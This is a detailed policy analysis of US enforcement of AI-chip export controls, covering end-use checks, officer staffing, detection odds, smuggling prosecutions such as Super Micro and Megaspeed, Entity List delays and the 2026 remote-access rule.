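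Commerce responded that its licensing follows the January rule, which added significant national security requirements, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). This describes the rule fairly but does not explain how officers applied it to these four companies. Commerce may have a legal argument that it did not make. The exporter certifies that the buyer is not a military end user as the export regulations define the term, and a company can be on the Pentagon's separate list without meeting that definition. Still, a reviewer would need a good reason to set the Pentagon's judgment aside, and Commerce has not given one publicly.

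Mast made a more specific allegation about two other companies in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, calling them fake companies and fronts for smuggling. Freedom Bunker says New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses. If so, a basic check of the buyers should have raised questions. But Mast discussed only what it would mean if the bureau had approved sales through them, so his allegation does not establish that it did.

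None of this shows how many chips reached China. Outlook India cites a Reuters report from May that about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 and none had received any. In July, Under Secretary Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Kessler's answer suggests the bureau had some information about deliveries, but neither he nor the committee has published a number.

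The bureau had warned against treating approvals as shipments. In 2021 the same committee released records of 301 licenses, worth almost $103 billion, for sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quotes the bureau's response that approved licenses were not enough to "derive meaningful insight into the exports going to these two companies". Less than four years later, the bureau wrote a regulation that would have measured each country's stock of AI chips by adding up licenses.

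## End-use checks abroad

Even accurate license records would have shown only what the bureau allowed. Someone would have had to check in person whether the chips were where the buyer said they would be. The bureau conducts two kinds of end-use checks: pre-license checks, which examine whether a proposed buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications, which examine whether the buyer has the goods and uses them as promised.

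Export control officers make most of these visits. They are bureau employees who work at US embassies and consulates, and most are former criminal investigators from the bureau.

### From watch list to report

Much of the public information about the procedure comes from GAO's February 2025 audit of how the bureau monitors exported firearms. The same officers also check semiconductors, so the steps apply to chips.

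If a Mexican cloud provider applied to the bureau for 5,000 H100s, staff would screen every company named in the application against an internal watch list of adverse information from earlier applications and checks. A match leads to a closer review and can end in a denial. Staff also use the list to decide which transactions warrant a visit.

This method starts from an application, but many buyers under the framework, such as the Osaka cloud company and the Brazilian university, would never have appeared in one. To choose which of them to check, staff would first have had to collect their names from emails and shipping records.

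If the bureau selects the Mexican provider, a supervisor opens a record in the investigations database and the bureau asks an official to make the visit. The bureau's guidance allows 14 days for a pre-license check and 60 days for a post-shipment verification.

A US export control officer has no police powers in Mexico. Officers abroad are formally on loan to the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that promotes US exports. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security told GAO that this status lets officers conduct checks as a compliance matter, separate from law enforcement. An officer can therefore ask for purchase orders, delivery records and a tour of the server rooms, but cannot search the building or compel anyone to answer.

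Checks also depend on the host government. Rules for checks differ by country and are complex in some regions, which is one reason the bureau prefers officers who live nearby. In China, visits go through the Ministry of Commerce, so a company there can expect some warning. The framework required government arrangements for national validated end users, which would have been a good opportunity to settle access in advance. For ordinary buyers, the bureau could have made access a license condition, but that would not have bound the Mexican government.

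After the visit, the officer writes a cable that should briefly describe the facility and what they did and learned. A supervisor then approves the cable and closes the case. GAO calls a satisfactory result "favorable", and a license can depend on it. One officer told GAO that every officer writes these cables in a different format. Supervisors may therefore be reviewing cables that cover different points, and the same data center could plausibly pass with one officer and fail with another.

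After an unfavorable check, the bureau can refuse the license and add the finding to its watch list. GAO's workforce audit notes that it can also put the company on the public Entity List or the less severe Unverified List, which is for companies whose reliability the bureau could not confirm. Sellers cannot use license exceptions for companies on the Unverified List, and they need a signed statement from the buyer before making a shipment that requires no license. Listing there would have been a heavy penalty under the framework, because the company would have lost the small-order and allied exceptions.

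Sometimes the government, rather than the company, prevents a check. In October 2022 the bureau adopted a two-step policy for this. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, the bureau starts the process of putting the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it starts the process of putting the company on the Entity List. This gives the company a strong reason to lobby its own government to allow the check. But the policy works only while the bureau's leaders keep adding names. In her July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren wrote that they had added none to the Entity List since October 9, 2025.

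### A visit to a data center

The provider's 5,000 H100s would fill 625 eight-chip servers. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts under load, so the site would need more than 6 megawatts of power, plus cooling. An empty office or a small warehouse could not house the servers, so a visit could quickly expose a fictitious buyer.

Checking that all the chips are present takes more work. The officer has to get a list of serial numbers from the seller and find those servers on the racks. An officer could reasonably check 30 randomly chosen servers in an afternoon. If the provider had sold 5 percent of its servers (31), the officer would have about a 79 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If it had sold only three, the chance would be about 14 percent.

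An officer cannot tell from the label on a server's case whether the chips are still inside. The officer has to open the machine or ask the operator to query the chips with software, and the software's evidence comes from the operator's own equipment. An operator with advance notice could also borrow servers from another site. The bureau could catch this by comparing serial numbers from visits to both sites, but only if officers had recorded them on both visits.

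Even a complete count confirms only what was there on the day of the visit. The provider could ship the servers out a week later. Software that reports a chip's location could cover some of the time between visits.

The officer also can't tell from the count who uses the chips. A Chinese company can rent the provider's H100s over the internet without moving any servers. The officer can ask for a customer list, but a front company on that list looks like any other customer.

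Under a country cap, a visit is most useful for discovering that chips are missing. It is a poor way to find chips above the cap, because the officer visits sites the bureau already knows about. A Mexican company that bought smuggled H100s would not tell the bureau where it installed them.

### How many checks the bureau makes

| Fiscal year | Checks completed | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,033 | not given |
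| 2023 | 1,509 | not given |
| 2024 | over 1,440 | 60 |
| 2025 | 1,840 | 73 |

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report, 54 of the 1,840 end-use checks in 2025 took place before the bureau decided on a license, and 1,786 took place after shipment. Export control officers made about 88 percent of all the checks.

The number of checks rose by about 28 percent in 2025, although the bureau had hardly any more officers. The officers may have worked harder or planned their trips better, but they may also have made shorter visits or chosen easier ones. Each visit counts as one check, whether it is a walk around a warehouse or a day in a data center.

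The 54 pre-license checks equal 0.18 percent of the roughly 30,500 applications processed in calendar 2025. The two periods overlap by only nine months, but the share would be tiny either way. A low share is not necessarily a failure, because many applications involve buyers the bureau already knows, and revisiting a well-known factory would add little. But the framework would have brought in many new buyers, in a market where a single order can be worth more than $100 million.

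The annual report does not break the checks down by product, so it gives no number for AI chips. The bureau's records must identify the goods in some way, because GAO was able to count firearms checks. According to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), a law passed in 2025 requires the bureau to tell two congressional committees the date, place and result of some checks each year. The requirement covers companies on the Entity List and a similar list of military end users, in countries under a US arms embargo. Most of the framework's buyers would have been in other countries and on neither list, and only aggregate statistics will be public, so the law will not supply the missing number.

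End-use checks in 2025 took place in 73 countries, some of them allies or adversaries outside the framework's capped group. That group had roughly 120 countries, so more than 47 of them went without a check of any kind.

### Officers and posts

In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had 11 positions for export control officers, plus an analyst in Ottawa who works with the Canadian government and does not conduct checks. The bureau's fiscal 2026 budget request, from mid-2025, lists 12 officers in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. This total appears to include the Ottawa analyst, so about 11 people were available for checks.

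Those 11 made about 1,620 checks in fiscal 2025, or 147 each. That is nearly three a week, in regions that can cover several countries. If any of the posts were empty for part of the year, the others did more. Dividing all 1,840 checks by 12 officers gives a similar 153, but the 1,840 include checks made by other people.

The officers also have duties besides end-use checks. All four whom GAO interviewed said that building relationships with foreign governments and organizing events for companies were primary functions of their role.

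The bureau called 12 officers "far too few to enforce export controls worldwide" and asked for 18 more, for a total of 30. Under Secretary Kessler gave a House subcommittee the same target in June 2025, according to Axios. Sponsors of a House bill to add officers complained that dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them (Export Compliance Daily, *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS*, 2025).

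Congress provided less money than the administration requested, and the number of enforcement officials overseas did not reach 30. In July 2026 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the fiscal 2027 request would increase that number from 25 to 65. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), a law firm's summary of the request, also gives 25 as the starting point and calls them all export control officers.

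It is unclear how many of the 25 posts were filled in mid-2026, but the number was probably between 12 and 25. Taken literally, Kessler's words mean that 25 people were already abroad. But he gave the number next to a comparison of authorized positions, and to fill them all the bureau would have had to choose 13 officers and move them overseas within six months of getting the money.

Based on the worked estimate of filings, the bureau would have made 380 visits a year in the low case and 1,910 in the high case if it had made one for every large licensed order, every validated end-user applicant and every tenth small-order buyer in the capped countries. At 147 visits per officer, it would have needed roughly three more officers in the low case and 13 in the high case.

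On paper, the overseas staff grew by the same number, 13, between 2025 and 2026. The fiscal 2026 request included $19.5 million for overseas enforcement, or about $650,000 for each of the 30 planned officers if all the money was for them. At that rate, 13 more officers would not cost much, around $8.4 million a year. But none of these officers would have been in place in May 2025, and a visit to a large data center takes longer than the average check.

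### One hundred checks at 1,000 sites

Suppose companies hold AI chips at 1,000 sites around the world, the owners of 20 sites have secretly sent their chips to China, and the bureau visits 100 sites at random each year. Each site then has a 10 percent chance of a visit in any given year.

The bureau misses every diverter only if all 100 visits go to the 980 honest sites. The probability is the number of ways to choose 100 honest sites divided by the number of ways to choose any 100:

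C(980, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 0.12

The bureau therefore has about an 88 percent chance of visiting at least one diverter. Each of the 20 diverters has a 90 percent chance of escaping a visit, so the chance that all of them escape is roughly 0.9^20, or 12 percent.

That sounds like a strong program, but on average the bureau visits only two of the 20 diverters. The other 18 are left alone.

If an owner would gain $5 million by diverting chips and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, his expected gain is 90 percent of $5 million, or $4.5 million. To outweigh that, the penalty would have to exceed $45 million, nine times the gain. A large cloud company would lose far more than $45 million if it could no longer buy American chips, so occasional random checks may be enough to deter it. A shell company set up for one purchase has almost nothing to lose, so the bureau can only stop it by checking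 before the sale. The bureau made 54 such checks in 2025 for all products.

Raising the number of visits to 500 a year would give each owner an even chance of being visited, so a penalty would only have to match the gain from a violation to deter it. At the 2025 pace, that many visits would take three to four officers. Under the high estimate, however, the framework would have had 6,000 small-order buyers in the capped countries alone, and 500 visits would have reached only 8 percent of them.

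For a cap, the 18 sites that the bureau misses matter more than the two it finds. If each site had 1,000 H100s, the diverters would have moved 20,000 chips, and the bureau would detect 2,000 of them. Its records would still list the other 18,000, more than a third of one country's three-year cap, in the wrong country, because random checks correct the records only for the sites inspected.

Random end-use checks can show roughly how common diversion is. If visits to 100 randomly chosen sites out of 1,000 find diversion at two, the best estimate is that 20 of the 1,000 are diverting chips, although the true number could be anywhere from about three to nearly 70. A year without any findings would be weak reassurance. Even if 28 sites were diverting chips, 100 random visits would miss all of them one time in 20.

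These figures assume that a visit always exposes a diverter. If half of the diverters could fool the officer with borrowed servers or good paperwork, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 88 to about 64 percent, and the bureau would catch one a year on average.

The bureau does not choose sites at random, and good information would improve its results considerably. Suppose its analysts identify 200 risky sites that include 15 of the 20 diverters. If officers make 80 of their visits there and 20 elsewhere, they will reach about six diverters, compared with two if they chose sites at random.

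The improvement depends on how many diverters are on the list. If the 200 sites include only four, their proportional share, the officers reach two on average, the same as with random visits. If smugglers have learned which features attract attention and only one of the 20 diverters is on the list, the officers reach fewer than one on average. Sites off the list would also have only a 2.5 percent chance of a visit, and the results could not be used to estimate diversion across all sites. A sensible program would therefore keep some random visits even if its targeting was good.

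Suppose that one country with 300 of the 1,000 sites, including 10 of the 20 diverters, blocks all checks. If the bureau moves its 100 visits to the other 700 sites, it still has about a 79 percent chance of catching at least one diverter, down from 88 percent. But the 10 diverters in the closed country now face no risk of a check, and buyers elsewhere have a good reason to move there. A report to Congress that gave only the total number of checks would show no change, because officers still made 100 visits.

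Refusals by individual companies are harder to interpret. If 100 companies receive a request for a visit, two of them are diverters, and both diverters and 5 percent of the honest companies refuse, there will be about seven refusals. Listing all seven companies would punish five honest ones, while ignoring the refusals would let both diverters go. The October 2022 policy gives companies time to change their minds, which should reduce refusals by honest companies, but it also gives a diverter up to 60 days to bring servers back or invent an explanation.

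### What the firearms audit found

Congress asked GAO to review firearms exports after the 2020 transfer to Commerce. GAO interviewed four export control officers and examined the end-use checks from fiscal 2021 to 2023.

The officers' coverage had large gaps. No officer was responsible for the Western Hemisphere or most of Africa, and 26 of the 36 countries at high risk of firearms diversion were in no officer's area. Officers made only about 55 percent of the firearms checks. Special agents from the United States made 38 percent, and diplomats and trade officials made the remaining 7 percent.

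The special agents travel in teams for about two weeks at a time. They know the law but are usually unfamiliar with the country they visit. Because they must arrange trips weeks ahead, they can rarely meet the 14-day deadline for a pre-license check, and they made only four such checks in three years. They usually travel between May and September, after Congress has passed the bureau's annual budget. The government ran on stopgap funding for about a third of the period GAO examined.

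The bureau therefore relied on diplomats and trade officials for many of the urgent checks, asking for their help as a "favor". It had no written agreement with either agency on who was qualified to do them. On at least two occasions, local embassy employees carried out checks alone, against bureau policy. Neither the bureau nor the trade officials GAO interviewed had known about this.

The bureau also had no training course for new officers. It told GAO that new officers shadow an outgoing or former officer for a week or two, but none of the four officers had overlapped with a predecessor. Its written procedure and officer handbook dated from 2016, and the officers either did not know about the procedure or did not find it useful.

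Trade officials promote American exports, and a failed check can stop an export. They made 14 of the firearms checks, and in 11 of these the official was also recruiting foreign buyers for a large US gun show. In two cases, the official registered the buyer as a delegate to the show while completing the check. Commerce agreed that this could be a conflict of duties, but disagreed with GAO's view that export control officers have a similar conflict when they help with trade promotion.

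The bureau also could not tell whether its checks were on time, because its database recorded when a supervisor opened and closed a case but not when the visit happened. A third of the firearms cases had the same opening and closing date. The rest stayed open for an average of 159 days for pre-license checks and 91 days for post-shipment verifications, including any time a report spent waiting for approval.

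### Do the findings apply to chips?

The coverage gaps matter less for chips than for guns, at least today. The bureau has posts in Taipei, Singapore, Dubai and New Delhi, near many of the places where companies make, trade or install AI chips. Officers made 88 percent of all checks in 2025 but only 55 percent of the earlier firearms checks, which suggests that firearms are an unusually difficult case. But a nearby post does not guarantee detection. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia.

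The framework would have made the gaps matter more, because Mexico, Brazil and most of Africa were under its caps. To visit the Mexican cloud provider before licensing its 5,000 H100s, the bureau would probably have had to ask a trade official in Mexico City or let the 14-day deadline pass.

The averages of 159 and 91 days may not hold for chips, because guns often go to countries without an officer, where visits are harder to arrange. But the bureau used the same database for every product, so it could not readily have shown that its chip checks were faster. The bureau began introducing a new system in October 2024, but its officials said completing it would depend on funding.

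The findings on training apply directly to chips, since the officers and procedures are the same, but the conflict of duties may be worse. Trade officials told GAO that since 2022 they have focused on priorities including critical and emerging technologies, and that they had no plans to take part in gun shows. The bureau's leaders now also promote some chip sales, and their annual report lists technology partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among the year's achievements. An officer in Dubai could have to report that a buyer in one of those partnerships had failed a check.

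Commerce accepted all seven recommendations GAO made to it, including training for new officers and a review of whether regions without an officer need one. Neither change would give officers the technical knowledge to inspect a data center. The bureau hires them for their experience with investigations or export law, which is enough to compare the serial number on a rifle with an invoice. They would need technical training or an engineer with them to confirm that a server still contains its eight H100s, but the engineers in the 2026 and 2027 budget requests are meant to help agents build cases.

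## Investigations, the Entity List and penalties

If an officer visited the Mexican cloud provider and found servers missing, Export Enforcement's special agents would take over. Their case could end in a criminal charge, a civil penalty, a warning letter or no action at all. Separately, the US government could put the provider on the Entity List.

### From a lead to an outcome

Leads come from end-use checks, from analysts who compare shipping and license records, and from companies that report themselves or their competitors. Agents then ask sellers for records, interview people and arrange visits abroad. They can also stop goods on their way out of the country. In fiscal 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security reported 705 detentions, 232 seizures and 455 warning letters.

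In a civil case, the bureau generally has to show only that a company broke the rules, and most companies settle. In a criminal case, federal prosecutors must also prove that the violation was willful. The Department of Justice decides whether to bring charges, so the bureau's agents can spend years on a case that prosecutors then decline.

The End-User Review Committee can add a company to the Entity List without proof of a violation if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens US national security or foreign policy. According to the Federal Register (2024), the committee adds companies by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury. The committee would also have approved the framework's validated end users.

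| Step | Who does the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a lead | Analysts | Enforcement staff |
| Records and interviews | Special agents | Enforcement staff |
| Inspection abroad | Mostly export control officers | Enforcement staff, if the host government agrees |
| Civil penalty | Agents and Commerce lawyers | Senior enforcement officials |
| Criminal charge | Agents and federal prosecutors | Department of Justice |
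| Entity List entry | Analysts who write up the evidence | The committee, and then the Commerce leaders who publish the rule |

Most of this work takes staff time, so a shortage of agents would slow it. Adding a party to the Entity List also requires evidence and a decision, and political appointees can delay that decision no matter how many analysts the bureau has.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, went through most of these steps. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments took the unusual step of describing the open case in a joint statement, to correct what they called inaccurate information (Department of Justice, 2026). Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the timeline. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its monitoring turned up signs of diversion. In May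 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. Also in June, bureau agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, after which the Justice Department took the lead.

Seventeen months after the inspection, the departments had announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Prosecutors often make such requests to protect their evidence, so the pause alone does not indicate neglect.

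### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers made by the US company Super Micro to China without a license, in what the bureau calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. According to the allegations in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. At least $510 million of them allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

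The $2.5 billion is therefore the value of what the company bought, and prosecutors have specified diversions worth only about a fifth of that. They allege that most of the rest also went to China, but no court has tested either claim.

Ting-Wei Sun, a Super Micro contractor and one of three defendants, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The charges against these two have not been proved. Super Micro is not a defendant.

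The case shows strength and weakness in enforcement. The bureau led the investigation jointly with other agencies and put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment. But prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before the charges, and that the defendants also deceived a Commerce inspector. The servers contained chips equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, nearly three times what the framework would have allowed a capped country over three years.

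### Where the $324 million came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that it imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. The 2025 total includes $108 million in civil penalties and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. Indictments rose 45 percent, from 112 to 162, in a year when the bureau lost about a fifth of its staff.

Two cases account for three-quarters of the announced total. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, agreed to a civil penalty of $95.3 million and a criminal fine of $78.5 million for supplying a Chinese military university on the Entity List. In the other case, a man convicted of aircraft fraud involving helicopter parts for the Philippines forfeited $70.2 million. The bureau suspended half of Cadence's civil penalty until the company paid its criminal fine, so the announced total may exceed what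 the government collects.

Excluding the Cadence penalty, civil penalties totaled about $13 million in 2025, compared with $10 million in 2024. In February 2026, the bureau fined Applied Materials $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. The Cadence and Applied Materials penalties suggest that the bureau will punish large American companies over sales to China.

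Its case lists for fiscal 2025 say less about AI chips. The bureau counts 53 administrative actions:

- Twenty-nine were orders denying export privileges to people whom courts had already convicted.
- Thirteen were temporary denial orders, which cut a company off from US goods to prevent further violations. Most of them renewed existing orders against Russian airlines.
- Eleven were settlements, ten of them with a fine.

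The bureau also counts 65 criminal convictions and describes 63 of them, leaving out two that courts had sealed. Twenty-eight of the 63 involved guns, gun parts or ammunition. None involved AI chips, and the closest were the Cadence case and a shipment of chipmaking equipment to China.

Chip cases take time. The departments said in their joint statement that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration (Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*). That is a small number compared with the 162 indictments in 2025 alone, although a single chip case can involve far more money than dozens of gun cases.

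Penalty totals would be a poor measure of how much diversion the bureau catches even if every case were about chips. Suppose smugglers divert 100,000 chips a year. In the first year, agents trace 30,000 to shell companies with empty bank accounts and collect almost nothing. In the second, they trace only 5,000, but a large American manufacturer sold those chips carelessly and pays a $200 million penalty. Penalties rise even though the share of diversion caught falls from 30 percent to 5 percent.

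Penalty totals also lag behind enforcement work. The bureau records a penalty when a case ends, often years after the shipments, so most of the 2025 cases probably began under earlier leaders, and the effect of the 2025 staff losses may not appear for several years. A low total could also mean that companies had stopped breaking the rules, but to confirm that, the bureau would need to know how many chips smugglers had moved.

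### How many chips reached China

The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling to China is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. It puts the computing power smuggled by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate covers chips that entered China and excludes computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad.

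Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had alleged to be diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000.

For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese market for smuggled chips by the number of chips each one sold in a year. It put the number of sellers in 2024 at 38 to 150 and annual sales per seller at about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added chips that buyers had brought in without a dealer, which gave a median of about 700,000 chips.

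Super Micro, with 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, with 111,000, make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. The Megaspeed figure comes from news reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers. The missing 50,000 might have gone to China, but they might also have been in storage or at another site. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none reached China.

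The share of smuggling that investigators and reporters detect matters even more. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 520,000 at 25 percent, and 1.3 million at 10 percent. No one has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its median of 25 percent on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI's rate also includes cases that journalists found, so the bureau's own rate would be lower.

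Combining the two estimates also made the result look a little more certain than it is. Epoch AI averaged its simulated results, which narrowed the range and, as it acknowledges, raised the median. If both methods miss the same things, such as deals that neither prosecutors nor reporters learned of, averaging does not correct the error.

Other estimates are similar in size but not fully independent. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology policy, extended the CNAS figure into 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also borrowed much of its market model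 from CNAS.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares the $3.8 billion of servers that China recorded importing from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 with the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded exporting to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods that pass through a third country, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

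The range is too wide to determine what share of smuggling the bureau stops. Even the low end, 290,000, is nearly six times the three-year cap the framework would have given Mexico, so the bureau fell well short of stopping all smuggling.

### Thirteen months without a listing

The bureau added 463 entries to the Entity List in 2022, 465 in 2023 and 142 in 2025. It made the last of the 2025 additions on October 9, in the Federal Register's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), and then added none for more than 13 months. The previous gap of a year or more was in 2008, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

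On November 23, 2026, the bureau listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). A Commerce official said all six had some link to Megaspeed. The listing came two weeks after a scandal put the company on front pages.

During the gap, the government reportedly held off adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*, drawing on Reuters, attributes this to the administration wanting to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In July 2026 Senator Warren asked, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, whether the End-User Review Committee was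 still meeting regularly.

Four former Commerce officials, speaking anonymously, gave CBS News a harsher account in November. One said that adding companies to the Entity List had come to "a complete stop". The same official said enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that had received Nvidia chips, and that Commerce directors did nothing about it. Others said that Under Secretary Kessler insisted on approving even minor decisions, and that up to 50 skilled employees, including experts on chips and diversion, had left the bureau in 18 months. According to federal personnel records, three of the bureau's senior posts were vacant, including the principal deputy for export enforcement.

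Commerce did not respond to CBS News. The closest it has come to a reply is the joint statement, which credits Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department with "excellent work" on Megaspeed and cites the rise in penalties. The statement does not explain the gap in listings, and The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that it never mentions the Entity List.

The Federal Register confirms the former officials' account of the listings, but outsiders cannot check what they say about internal decisions, and they may have grievances. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also publicly blamed Commerce for failing to act on chip controls that his department and the State Department supported, saying that Commerce "has the pen". Treasury and State would have had a majority on the committee if Defense or Energy had joined them, but Commerce chairs it and publishes its decisions. President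 Trump later backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

A lack of staff cannot explain most of the gap. Officials had already flagged more than 100 companies, and the bureau listed Megaspeed within a week of the joint statement. The timing also points to trade policy. The last listings came a month before the bureau suspended its Affiliates Rule over trade talks with China (Federal Register (2025)). The leaders did not oppose listing companies in general, since they had added dozens in 2025 before the gap began.

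Megaspeed's case is less clear than those of the other companies. If Justice asked Commerce to hold off, the delay may have protected the criminal investigation, though the need for secrecy largely ended once the case was public. That explanation would not apply to the more than 100 unrelated companies.

The delay mattered even though Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, because Nvidia's "no sell" list binds only Nvidia, while an Entity List entry binds every supplier. According to Epoch AI, Megaspeed also bought from a server maker, Aivres.

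Critics also question the scope of the Megaspeed listing. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, noted that it lacks the usual footnote extending restrictions to foreign-made goods that use US technology, which matters because most advanced chips come from Taiwan. The bureau disagrees, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made. A Commerce official said existing rules already cover all AI chips shipped abroad, which is consistent with the bureau's broad foreign direct product rule.

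The gap in listings should not be blamed for most of the smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate ends with 2025, less than three months after the gap began, and it includes about 159,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2024, when the Biden administration was still running the bureau. Frequent listing did not prevent diversion then, partly because a smuggler can set up a new company faster than officials can build a case against the old one.

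Resources matter more in the investigations themselves. Agents have 23 cases each, few specialists to help them and experienced colleagues leaving, so they will take longer to follow servers through several countries. The administration has requested hundreds more agents, which would address that problem. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts has proposed a bill that would force a decision on blacklisting within 30 days, which would address the leaders' delays. A deadline would not help agents build cases faster, and the leaders could still meet it by deciding not to list a company.

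## Shifting checks to exporters, data centers, auditors and chips

Hundreds of new agents would take years to hire and train, and an officer abroad can still visit only about three buyers a week. To check more chips per official, the Bureau of Industry and Security can make companies do part of the work or get information from the chips themselves. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that ended the framework on November 19, shifted much of the checking to the companies that sell chips and the data centers that run them.

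### Customer checks on rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. The bureau had advised companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that advice, a data center in Malaysia could buy H100s and rent them to a company in Beijing.

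Under the new rule, a seller needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if it knows the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) equates the threshold, about 750 H100s, to four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 systems. The threshold is less than half of what the framework would have let one customer import each year as small orders.

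The Mexican cloud provider from the earlier examples could now buy its 5,000 H100s without a license for Mexico itself, but its supplier would have to find out who would rent them. If Chinese companies took no more than about 15 percent of the chips, the sale would stay under the threshold. Above that, the supplier would need a license, and the bureau would decide applications case by case.

The supplier has to obtain and keep records of the data center's own customer checks, including whether any customer has owners in China or another D:5 country, according to a client alert in the National Law Review (2026). If the data center can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Suppliers therefore gain little by not asking. They also have to warn each buyer that it will need its own license if it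 later starts renting that much computing power to such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centers that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The only exemption is for systems that recommend products or content to users, and companies have to file a report with the bureau to use it.

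According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the control also covers a customer from another country that trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The data center therefore has to know something about its customers' customers, and the supplier relies on what the data center learns.

The bureau still has to decide license applications, ask suppliers for their records and check whether the records are true. Suppliers have to be able to produce the records but don't have to submit them all, so officers will see most of them only if they ask. The information in them will also have passed through two companies that both wanted the sale.

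A front company in Singapore whose Chinese owner hides behind a local nominee could pass careful checks by both companies. A Chinese company could also split its order. The bureau adds up computing power across "linked" data centers, which share work as a single pool, but the company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, 7,000 in all, without any provider reaching the threshold. The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported.

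Nvidia's own limit is much looser. In November it told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. The Mexican provider could meet that condition while renting 2,450 H100s to Chinese companies, more than three times what the bureau allows without a license.

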